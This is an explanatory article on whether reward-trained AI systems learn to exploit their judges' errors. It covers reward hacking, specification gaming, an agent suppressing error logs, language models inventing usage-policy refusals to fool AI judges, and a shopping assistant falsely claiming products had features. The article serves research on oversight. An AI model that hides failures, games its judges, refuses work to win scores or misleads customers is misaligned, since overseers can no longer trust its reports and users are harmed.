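# Do AI systems learn to seek out situations where their human judges make mistakes?

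## What does it mean to steer toward a judge's errors?

Developers train many AI systems on ratings. A judge, either a person or a program, scores what the system has done, and a training program adjusts the system to raise its scores. The system can earn higher scores by doing its task better or by acting in situations where the judge easily makes mistakes. The question is whether training pushes systems toward those situations.

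The standard example is a simulated robot hand that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach to grasp a ball. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one in which the hand did better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported that the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. A flat picture from one camera does not show depth, so the raters could not tell a grasp from a hand hovering in front of the ball. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate.

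### How a verdict trains an agent

Researchers call the system being trained the agent. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, or situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions earn a numerical reward, and the training program changes the policy so that actions with high rewards become more common. In an Atari game, the points can serve as the reward. A backflip has no points, so OpenAI's staff spent two hours writing a reward formula for one. The resulting flip was less elegant than one an agent learned from about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

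Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method behind those choices. Three processes run side by side:

- The agent acts, and its policy shifts toward actions with a high predicted reward.
- Now and then a person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, or that they are equal, or that no comparison is possible.
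- A separate program, the reward model, learns from these answers to predict what people prefer, and its predictions become the agent's reward.

If the reward model assigns total rewards of R₁ and R₂ to two clips, its predicted probability that a person prefers the first is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The agent therefore learns from a model of human approval, which reflects people's mistakes as well as their wishes.

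This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the same steps for chatbots, with text in place of video. A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how a large Llama model continues the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain and a White House announcement. RLHF and other training after that first stage make such a model answer like an assistant. The judge can also be another language model, which reads the answer and passes or fails it.

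The effect of a judge's mistakes on training depends on whether they are random or predictable. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming that the rater answers at random one time in ten. These mistakes fall evenly on all clips, so an agent has nothing to gain from them. The raters of the robot hand, however, would have approved the same false grasp again and again from that camera angle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, describes such errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable", in a passage that the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* examines. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic judges, random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that the agent can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse.

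Identifying a judge's errors requires a gold label, which is the best available verdict on whether an output is correct, reached independently of the judge. The gold label can be the answer in the back of the book for a mathematics problem, or the result of a thorough set of tests for a computer program, but a poem has none. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* presents human preferences as what developers use when no right answer exists, which means that gold labels tend to be missing where the judge matters most. Experimenters therefore rely on mathematics, code and reading questions, where they can check whether the judge was right.

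With gold labels, we can compute the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts as right. If an agent gives 100 wrong answers and the judge accepts 30, the rate is 30%. A judge may also reject right answers, but that mistake drives the agent away from what it was doing, whereas a false positive rewards it for being wrong. The false positive rate depends on the agent as well as the judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an automatic judge caught 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once a stronger model was writing them.

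An output or a state is hard to judge when the judge's error rate on it is high, whatever the cause. Casper and colleagues list several causes. Raters may see only part of what happened, as with the hand, or they may lack time or attention. Some work is also too hard for them to judge well. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

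### Three different claims

The claim that AI systems steer toward their judges' errors can mean three things, and the weakest of them follows almost entirely from arithmetic.

Suppose a buyer has a surveyor inspect forty houses and picks the one with the best report. That report is more likely than most to be too favorable, because missing a crack makes a house's report better. If the surveyor misses more problems in houses where he cannot get under the floors, those houses will come out on top more often than they should. This is the selection effect, in which the top-scored option tends to have a score that is too high, even without intent or learning. It appears whenever a developer has a model write twenty answers and keeps the one the judge likes best.

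Suppose a builder hears about his mistakes only when customers find them, so he gets complaints about exposed pipes but none about boxed-in ones. After twenty years he boxes in every pipe he can, and he may sincerely believe that it looks better. He has a learned disposition to produce hard-to-judge work more often, even if he has never thought about inspectors.

Another builder knows that the town's inspector has a bad knee and never climbs to the attic, so he runs the cheap wiring up there. He is steering toward the inspector's errors, because he uses what he has learned about them to choose where to cut corners.

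A learned tendency is enough to explain what the robot hand did. The agents in that work began by moving at random. Some of those movements would have put the hand in front of the ball, and they became more frequent because raters approved of them. To aim at misleading the raters, the agent would have needed some representation of the camera or of the person watching through it.

People disagree about whether training tends to move an agent from habit to aiming. One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argues that it does, because an agent that pursues the ratings gets more reward wherever they differ from what they should measure, so training favours that agent. The other, Eli Tyre, replies that an agent early in training doesn't know in detail where its ratings come from, so it would first pick up simpler likes and dislikes, such as an aversion to hurting people,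 and some of these might last. The disagreement depends on which motives form first and whether later training wears them away, which is hard to settle by argument.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers can show the selection effect without training anything, by having the judge rank many outputs from one fixed source and comparing the judge's errors on the top-ranked outputs with its errors on the rest.

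To test for a learned tendency, the experimenter has the same system answer the same questions before and after training, one answer each, and checks whether the judge's error rate has risen. A rise also supports the selection effect, because training on a judge's scores is selection repeated many thousands of times. A rise in the score alone supports neither claim. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that real improvement and growing exploitation of the judge both raise the score, and that a stronger reference is needed to separate them. In its medical tests, a panel of stronger judges rechecked the credit a weak judge gave. The rate of undeserved credit began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points over training, with agents of three different sizes.

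Neither result would show that the agent was aiming at the judge's errors, because its preference would have to follow that judge's own pattern of errors. If the inspector were replaced by one who climbs stairs but never looks in the cellar, a builder who was aiming would move his cheap wiring to the cellar as soon as he heard the news, while a builder acting from habit would keep boxing in pipes. With the robot hand, one could have moved the camera and watched whether the hand blocked the new line of sight at once or only after a new round of approval.

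The timing matters because blind repetition can also produce habits that fit a particular judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. Some of those judges accept absurd answers as correct, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues first taught the model to produce 14 such patterns occasionally, then let training run and watched which pattern took hold first. They could predict this by multiplying how often the model already produced each pattern by the judge's false positive rate for it. In all 12 of the main runs where any pattern took hold, the one with the highest product did so first. It also had the highest false positive rate in only six of those runs.

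An agent with a model of its judge's errors would presumably have always used the pattern that judge was most likely to accept. This one seems to have found a pattern that was rewarded by chance and repeated it. Its habits still came to reflect its own judge's errors, because its rewards depended on that judge's false positive rates. Exploitation appeared only on hard problems because the training method scores eight attempts at a problem against one another. When nearly all the honest attempts fail, an accepted fake scores well above the rest and is reinforced much more strongly.

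If an agent has trained against a judge for a long time, a match between its habits and the judge's errors is weak evidence that it is aiming for those errors. A change in behaviour when only the agent's information about the judge has changed is better evidence. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. The first set described a grader, their word for a judge, that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the second set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. The copies then faced a coding task in which they could keep an explicit promise or break it to get the task done. Copies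 of a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after training on the second. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Those models were guided by a representation of their judge. A model needs one to aim for the judge's errors, though it can earn high reward without one. But the documents described the judge's preferences, not its mistakes, so whether a model would use such a representation to look for the judge's blind spots is a separate question.

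A smaller check found no sign that agents exploit weak judges' poor arithmetic. If they did, arithmetic slips should be more common in the errors of agents trained under weaker judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found them in 10, 12 and 9 cases out of 40, from the weakest judge to the strongest, though samples of 40 could hide a modest difference. The same paper describes work by Zhou (2026) in which the judge's pass rate rose, accuracy stayed flat, and the errors also fooled judges from other model families. Such errors look more like a general habit than knowledge of one judge.

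### Flattery, obvious cheats and harder ground

Flattery is a related fault. Casper and colleagues call it sycophancy and describe it as pandering to the biases of the people who rate. A chatbot that agrees with a user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia is exploiting the known human liking for agreement. The question's difficulty plays no part, since anyone could look up the answer. One rough way to distinguish flattery from exploiting difficulty is to give the judge more time and better tools. That should help a judge facing an argument too complicated to follow, but do much less for one who simply enjoys being agreed with.

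Other exploits would not fool a person who looked at them. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that steered a boat in a racing game and was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course. It went round in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race. The fault was in the reward formula, and anyone who glanced at the screen would see the problem. Similarly, the lone brace in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues gets past certain programs but would not get past a person. Such cases show how strongly training pushes agents to exploit any gap in the reward, but they are poor evidence that agents drift toward what is complex or hard to check.

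An agent can also raise its judge's error rate by moving to harder tasks, without making any given task harder to judge. For example, a judge might wrongly accept 10% of wrong answers on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. If a fifth of the agent's wrong answers are to hard questions, the overall false positive rate is 16%. If that share grows to four fifths, the rate rises to 34%, even though the judge is no worse on either kind of question. An experimenter who sees only the totals cannot tell this shift from answers becoming more deceptive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, guarded against this confusion by counting false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll criticize other parts of the set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via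 RLHF'*.

An experiment that gives the agent a fixed list of questions can't test whether it would seek out difficult ones. Testing that requires giving the agent some control over which state comes next. A chess engine, for example, influences which positions arise, and a setting called contempt makes it avoid simple ones against a weaker opponent. But harder problems don't always benefit the agent. One automatic judge covered in *Checking the Checkers* rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of its problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. An agent that gave correct answers would therefore have good reason to stay with the easy problems.

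## Why would an agent gain by being hard to judge?

A judge's score for an answer is the answer's true value plus the judge's error. When answers are hard to judge, the errors are larger, so luck has more influence on which answer scores highest.

### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose the true values of an agent's answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge's errors follow a separate bell curve, with mean 0 and variance s², and have nothing to do with quality. This judge overrates answers as often as it underrates them. Its scores have a variance of 1 + s², but only the 1 comes from real differences between answers. The best estimate of an answer's true value is the score multiplied by that real share of the variance:

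expected true value = score ÷ (1 + s²)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a more general version of this formula for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They interpret it to mean that part of the selection goes into finding better answers and the rest into finding noise, in proportion to the variances of answer quality and noise.

If the agent writes 100 simple answers, on which the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 2.80. Dividing by 1.25 gives that answer a true value of 2.24. If the agent instead writes 100 complex answers, on which the judge's error has a standard deviation of 2, the top score doubles to about 5.61, but the true value of the top answer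 falls by half, to 1.12.

Complex answers may also be worse to begin with, because they give the agent more chances to make mistakes. If they are worse by 1 on average, all their scores and true values drop by 1.

| 100 answers to choose from | Standard deviation of the judge's error | Top score | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| Complex | 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
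| Complex, and worse by 1 on average | 2 | 4.61 | 0.12 |

The winner in the last row still scores far higher than the best simple answer, though it is worth barely more than a simple answer picked at random, which is worth 0. If the agent mixes 50 of these inferior complex answers with 50 simple ones, a complex answer scores highest roughly nine times in ten.

In this model, complex answers don't raise the agent's average score. The judge's errors cancel out, so answers from the complex batch, which is worse, score −1 on average, while simple ones score 0. The agent gains only if someone keeps the top-scoring answers and discards the rest, or if the judge keeps making the same errors, so that training can reinforce the particular complex answers the judge overrates. In either case, the agent can gain more when the judge's errors are larger.

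Decision analysts call the gap between the winner's score and its true value the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The forum page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example, in which someone estimates the value of three options that are all worth 0. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser can expect to be disappointed by that much. Real differences between the options shrink the disappointment, but more slowly than the paper first reported. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler traced the original figures to a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are 1 apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average, not the 0.22 first reported.

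The winner's curse in auctions is a similar effect. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes an auction in which ten people bid for an item worth the same to all of them, but only one knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in five hundred auctions. Likewise, if one of ten equally good answers is so plain that the judge makes no error on it, that answer comes top only when the judge underrates all the other nine.

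A judge that knows how large its errors are can correct for them. It divides the best simple score, 2.80, by 1.25 and gets 2.24. For a complex answer from the inferior batch, it starts from that batch's average of −1 and adds only a fifth of the score's distance above that average, so a score of 4.61 becomes −1 + 5.61 ÷ 5, or 0.12. The judge therefore picks the simple answer. A complex answer from that batch would need a score of about 15 to be picked instead.

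Few judges could do this in practice, because they would need to know their error variance for each kind of answer, and gold labels are scarcest where answers are hardest to check. Averaging several judges reduces only the part of the error they don't share.

### Accept or reject

Many judges only pass or fail an answer, and their errors can affect the outcome even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a single proposed change that makes an AI system worse by some amount. The measurement error has a standard deviation equal to that amount, and the developer keeps the change if it measures as an improvement. This happens about 16% of the time, and in those cases the error averages 1.53 times the real harm.

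When a judge either passes or fails each answer, the agent's chance of approval depends on three numbers: the agent's chance of being right (p), the share of right answers the judge fails (m), and the share of wrong answers the judge passes, or false positive rate (f).

approval = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time on an easy task, where the judge rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. The judge approves 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 61%, of the agent's answers. On a hard task, the agent is right 40% of the time, and the judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 60% of wrong ones. The judge now approves 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 72%, of the answers. An agent that can choose between these tasks gets more approval on the hard one, where it is usually wrong and half of its approvals are mistakes.

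The advantage of being hard to judge disappears if the agent is right often enough. An agent with a 95% chance of being right on both tasks wins approval 91% of the time on the task that is easy to judge and 89% on the one that is hard to judge. The approval rates are equal when the agent is right about 91% of the time on each task. Below that, the agent wins approval more often on the hard-to-judge task, and the advantage is largest for an agent that is nearly always wrong.

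By the same formula, an extra ten percentage points of accuracy raise approval by 8.5 points on the easy task but by only 3 on the hard one, because the judge accepts so many wrong answers there. If the agent instead made its wrong answers on the hard task more convincing and raised f by ten points, approval would go up by 6 points, twice the gain from the extra accuracy.

The agent gains only if the judge is lenient when unsure. If the judge on the hard task rejected 49% of right answers, as the strict automatic judge in *Checking the Checkers* did, approval would fall from 72% to 56%, and the agent would do better on the easy task. A judge that rejects arguments it can't follow removes the incentive to be hard to judge, but it also rejects much good work.

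If an agent answers a fraction p of questions correctly, and its judge approves a fraction f of the wrong answers and rejects a fraction m of the correct ones, then approval exceeds accuracy by (1 − p)f − pm. This excess can never be more than 1 − p, the agent's error rate. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) derived this limit and tested it on language models that trained on their own verdicts about their own answers. One model got 21% of school mathematics problems right when it had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. After training, approval exceeded accuracy by about 74 percentage points, close to the limit of 79. On a related set of problems where the model could reason first, it started at 84% correct, and the excess after training was 9 points. On a test of factual questions that it mostly got right, its judge approved slightly fewer answers than were correct.

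Zhou also isolated the effect of selection by testing it without training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself, while hidden tests showed which ones worked. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points above the share that passed the tests. When the judge chose from all 16, the difference grew to 59 points. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%, so the larger search had mostly found programs that the judge wrongly approved.

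Most training programs let an agent choose how to answer, but not which tasks to do. The approval formula also applies to a choice between two ways of answering one question, such as a short calculation and a long argument from general principles. But under the training method that Lyu and colleagues used, a fake answer gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other attempts at the same problem. In one run, the judge accepted imitation system notices on 30% of problems, compared with 26% for the agent's answers in general, and the notices didn't spread.

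### When a wider search makes the winner worse

In the bell-curve model, the best-scored of a thousand answers is better on average than the best-scored of a hundred, however noisy the judge. The siren worlds thought experiment is meant to show that a wide search can do harm. It begins with a malicious superintelligence that designs possible futures for people to approve. It would design a world that looks irresistible under every check people know how to make, and hide the suffering in details they never examine. According to the argument, an unlimited search through possible worlds would find some of these worlds even without a designer, if they are possible at all, and they would rank at the top because they pass inspection best. Other top-ranked worlds might hide nothing and still be poor places to live, because the features that make a world look good to an inspector crowd out those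 that make it good.

A single siren world is enough to spoil a search, because the search ranks everything it finds and the siren ranks above all the rest. This is the reply to the objection that narrowing a search achieves nothing, since a narrow search contains, on average, the same proportion of bad worlds as a wide one.

Suppose that 1 answer in 100 is good and passes inspection, and that 1 in 10,000 is a trap that scores higher than any good answer. A list of 500 answers almost certainly includes a good one, and the chance that it includes a trap is about 5%. In a list of 50,000, that chance is over 99%. A judge who ranks every answer will put a trap first if there is one, and should therefore keep the list short. The objection is correct for a judge who takes the first answer that passes, because that answer is a trap about one time in a hundred however long the list is.

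A better objection is that a high score doesn't by itself make an option worse than a random one. If score and quality were unrelated among the options that pass inspection, the top-scored option would be of average quality. It would be worse than average only if the very highest scores were linked to low quality.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows how picking the highest-scoring answer can favor bad answers that are hard to judge. The paper assumes that quality has an upper limit, as it does when an answer can't be better than correct. If the judge's errors are bell-shaped with the same spread for every answer, adding candidates never makes the winner worse. If very large errors are common enough, an enormous score mostly reflects an enormous error, and the winner ends up no better than a random pick. But if the worst answers are also the hardest to judge, so that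 the errors vary most on them, the winner can end up worse than a random pick, even when the errors are bell-shaped.

A judge's average accuracy gives little warning of this. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, so the judge's mistakes there matter far more than its mistakes elsewhere. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, more search did harm even though the judge had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

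Gui and colleagues also looked for the effect in public collections of real answers covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and instruction-following. Reversals were rare, and all occurred in code generation. The collections held 32 answers per question, and the researchers point out that a curve still rising at 32 does not establish what would happen with more. For ordinary reward models and modest numbers of answers, picking the top-scored one usually helps.

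### Measuring the turning point

Gao and colleagues measured such a reversal in 2022. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as correct. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. Agents then optimized against the small models, either by keeping the best-scored of n answers or through reinforcement learning. As optimization continued, the small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell.

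To express the amount of optimization, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the agent's outputs have moved from what it produced at the start. For the best of n answers, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, which is about 1.9 when n is 100, they found that the gain in true score followed two curves:

- best of n: gain = d(α − βd)
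- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α is the early benefit of optimizing, and β is how fast that benefit shrinks. With best of n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so agents could optimize further before the true score fell.

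The selection formula implies that with bell-shaped random error, true value always rises with the score, so such error can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. If longer answers were better in its training examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example. A straight-line model predicts the outcomes of a treatment accurately on nearly all the data, but its recommendation lies at the far end of the range, where there is little data and the benefit it predicts does not exist. So even a simple answer can be hard to judge if it is unfamiliar, and optimization tends to move agents toward unfamiliar answers.

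Gao and colleagues treated the large model's judgments as correct by definition, so their experiments excluded the mistakes of human raters and could not have produced anything like the robot hand's false grasp. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

They had found no clean rule for how the turning point depends on the number of human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. The gain in true quality grew roughly as

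√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, more optimization brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Extra data helps slowly. By this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

### AI judges as targets

Developers now often use a language model as the judge, and some have it reason before giving a verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with both kinds of judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge, and smaller models learned to imitate its scores. When the smaller judges gave a score straight away, the agent's scores from the training judge rose and its scores from the gold judge eventually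 fell, as in the earlier study. When the smaller judges reasoned first, the agents came to score very highly with the gold judge as well.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the apparent success came from a trick. The agents had learned to refuse the user's request, cite a usage policy invented to fit it, and add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. The gold judge rated this highly, even though its instructions included a rule against outputs designed to win high scores. The trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which, as the judge on a public benchmark, preferred a small Llama model trained this way to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A person who had asked for a story would see at once that there was none, so these outputs were hard to judge only for other language models. Using a stronger AI judge as the gold label is therefore risky,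 because if it shares a fault with the training judge, it will count outputs that exploit that fault as good work.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports similar failures from commercial use. Wahi ran automatic loops that rewrote the instructions of AI systems, mostly for reviewing contracts, and kept a new version if it scored at least as well as the previous one. One loop produced instructions to use vocabulary the judge favoured in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding faulty clauses. In another case, a data error had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly kept reporting the omission and lost marks for it. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions, so its answers matched the wrong label.

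Wahi concludes that optimization exploits a judge's errors instead of averaging them out. The test sets had only 9 to 100 cases each, and the pass rates come from single runs, so the percentages are rough. A lawyer would also have easily spotted the stock vocabulary. The optimization loop took advantage of an easily exploited error in its judge, and the contracts it dealt with became no more complex.

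## What changes when the judge cannot see everything the agent does?

When ChatGPT searches the web, the user sees the answer but not the pages behind it. The user can still rate the answer thumbs up or thumbs down, but has to guess at part of what the agent did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what an agent learns from RLHF in that situation.

In their model, the agent passes through a sequence of states, each with a reward, and the rewards add up to the true return. The judge sees only observations, such as the lines of a log, and uses them to form a belief, which assigns a probability to each sequence of states that could have produced them. The judge's estimated return is the average return over those sequences, weighted by probability. The judge compares two runs using the choice formula that Christiano and colleagues used, but with estimated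 returns in place of true ones.

Standard RLHF assumes the judge saw everything. If each state always produces the same observation and the judge makes unlimited comparisons, the reward model matches the judge's estimates of return up to an additive constant. RLHF then selects the policy with the highest estimated return, regardless of its true return.

### An installation with hidden errors

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The judge reads the log. The agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 more for a working CUDA, but loses 5 if it tries to install CUDA and fails. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with "2>/dev/null" added to the command, which discards error messages. If CUDA fails to install with "2>/dev/null" added, nothing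 about CUDA appears in the log. The judge dislikes hidden failures, so the agent loses one extra point for them.

Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time. With normal logging, the agent ends with 11 points or −4, an average of 3.5. With errors hidden, it ends with 11 or −5, an average of 3, so normal logging is better.

The judge's estimates change. A log that ends after the drivers could mean that the agent stopped, which is worth 1, or that it hid a failure, which is worth −5. A judge who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2. A visible failure would have scored −4, so hiding it raises the judge's estimate by 2 points.

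| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF picks the last row, which the judge overrates by 1.5 points on average, because the installation fails half the time and the judge overrates each failure by 3 points.

A more suspicious judge would prevent this. Normal logging scores higher once the judge thinks the probability that a silent log hides a failure is above 5/6. In general, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the number of extra points lost when a failure is hidden, so if hiding a failure lost 5 extra points, the threshold would fall to 1/2. When Lang and colleagues trained agents with a simulated judge, the agents' behaviour switched at the predicted threshold.

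A judge's suspicion can also do harm. If CUDA installs correctly only one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the drivers and keep its 1 point. But the log then contains nothing about CUDA, and a judge who is 90% sure that this silence means a hidden failure values the log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging averages −2.5, and the judge scores these attempts correctly because the log shows whether they failed. RLHF therefore selects the CUDA attempt over stopping.

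When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is the best policy, but no level of suspicion from the judge leads the agent to stop. Hiding errors always looks better to the judge than stopping, because a failed attempt with its errors deleted leaves the same log as no attempt, while a successful attempt leaves a better one.

### Inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which the judge's estimate exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the shortfall in the other direction. Averaged over a policy's runs,

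estimated return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with the one that has the highest true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the judge than the best policy does and has a larger overestimation error. It shows overjustification if its true return is lower than the best policy's and its underestimation error is smaller. Throwing away the error messages is deceptive inflation, and attempting the doomed installation in full view is overjustification. In Daniel Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrates both faults with a child who has to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is taking a detour through the living room with the broom so that the parents, who are watching television,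 see it.

The paper's main theorem is that if RLHF selects some policy over the truly best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above, because the selected policy has a lower true return but a higher estimate, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, state the same point as an inequality: the judge's error must shift in the selected policy's favour by at least as much as the true return falls. In the CUDA example, the error shifts by 1.5 points and the true return falls by 0.5.

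The theorem does not guarantee that a judge with a partial view will get a bad agent, since a suspicious enough judge got the right one when CUDA was worth attempting. It describes the policy at the end of perfect training on unlimited comparisons, which real training doesn't reach. It also assumes that the judge reads logs in a fixed way without knowing the agent's policy. A judge who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would know how often silence meant failure, and would make no error on average. Filan points out that this is hard to arrange because the agent adapts to the judge. It learns to log everything if the judge expects concealment, and to conceal if the judge expects honesty.

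"Deceptive" is a strong word for what the definition covers. Emmons says the definition deliberately leaves out the agent's internal reasoning and applies to anything an agent learns by trial and error. The theorem is therefore about learned tendencies, and an agent can satisfy the definition without deliberately seeking its judge's errors. The theorem also doesn't imply that agents generally prefer to be hard to judge. An agent gains by hiding a failure if the judge's guess would be more favorable than the truth, and it gains by showing a success that the judge would otherwise doubt.

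### Correcting for what the judge believes

If developers knew how the judge interprets observations, they could apply each rating to what the judge thought had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with the robot hand from 2017, where approval of a false grasp would count as evidence that people like real grasps.

How precisely the judge's ratings determine the true return depends on what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. This is the set of changes to the returns that a change in rewards could produce and that average to zero under the judge's beliefs for every possible log. The judge would give the same ratings with or without such a change, so no amount of data could rule it out. In the paper's notation, the ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ converts rewards into returns and B converts returns into the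 judge's estimates. If it contains only zero, the ratings determine the true return up to a constant.

Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 100 points to the reward for one and subtracting 100 from the other changes no rating. A reward model could therefore fit all the data and still give the agent a high reward for suppressing errors.

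In a companion example, the judge's ratings leave no ambiguity about what each outcome is worth. An agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a mathematics package. Installing NumPy successfully normally leaves no message, so a silent log can mean that the agent succeeded or that it skipped the step. If the judge is 90% sure that silence means success, the agent learns to skip NumPy, and the judge overrates its work by 4.5 points. If the judge is only 10% sure, the agent learns to switch on long success messages, which the judge dislikes reading. But the other logs each have only one explanation, so developers can learn from their ratings what skipping NumPy is worth, then use the silent log's rating to work out the value of a silent success.

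Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four such settings with a simulated judge. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four. When the reward model took the judge's beliefs into account, training found the best policy in three, but in the fourth the agent still hid CUDA errors. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that setting too.

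The correction requires knowing the judge's beliefs, and people don't assign a probability to every possible history of a computer system. Small mistakes about those beliefs cause little harm when there is no ambiguity. Lang and Forré make the requirement more realistic by supposing that people judge a run by a few features, such as whether code is simple or contains a security flaw. Developers would then need to know only how strongly the judge believes each feature is present.

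### Tests with hidden facts

The agents in these examples choose among a handful of actions. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models as shopping assistants. Only the assistant could see a table of prices and features for three products. A larger language model played the customer. They scored each purchase by its true value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored more the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

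When customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value they received fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three models had that resolution, when none did. When Liang and colleagues instead showed customers a simulated outcome of the purchase before they gave a rating, satisfaction and true value rose together, and the assistant told the customer that no model was 8K. This suggests that the false claims arose largely because the judge lacked information. The original theory does not cover this setting, because it leaves out agents that tell the judge what happened.

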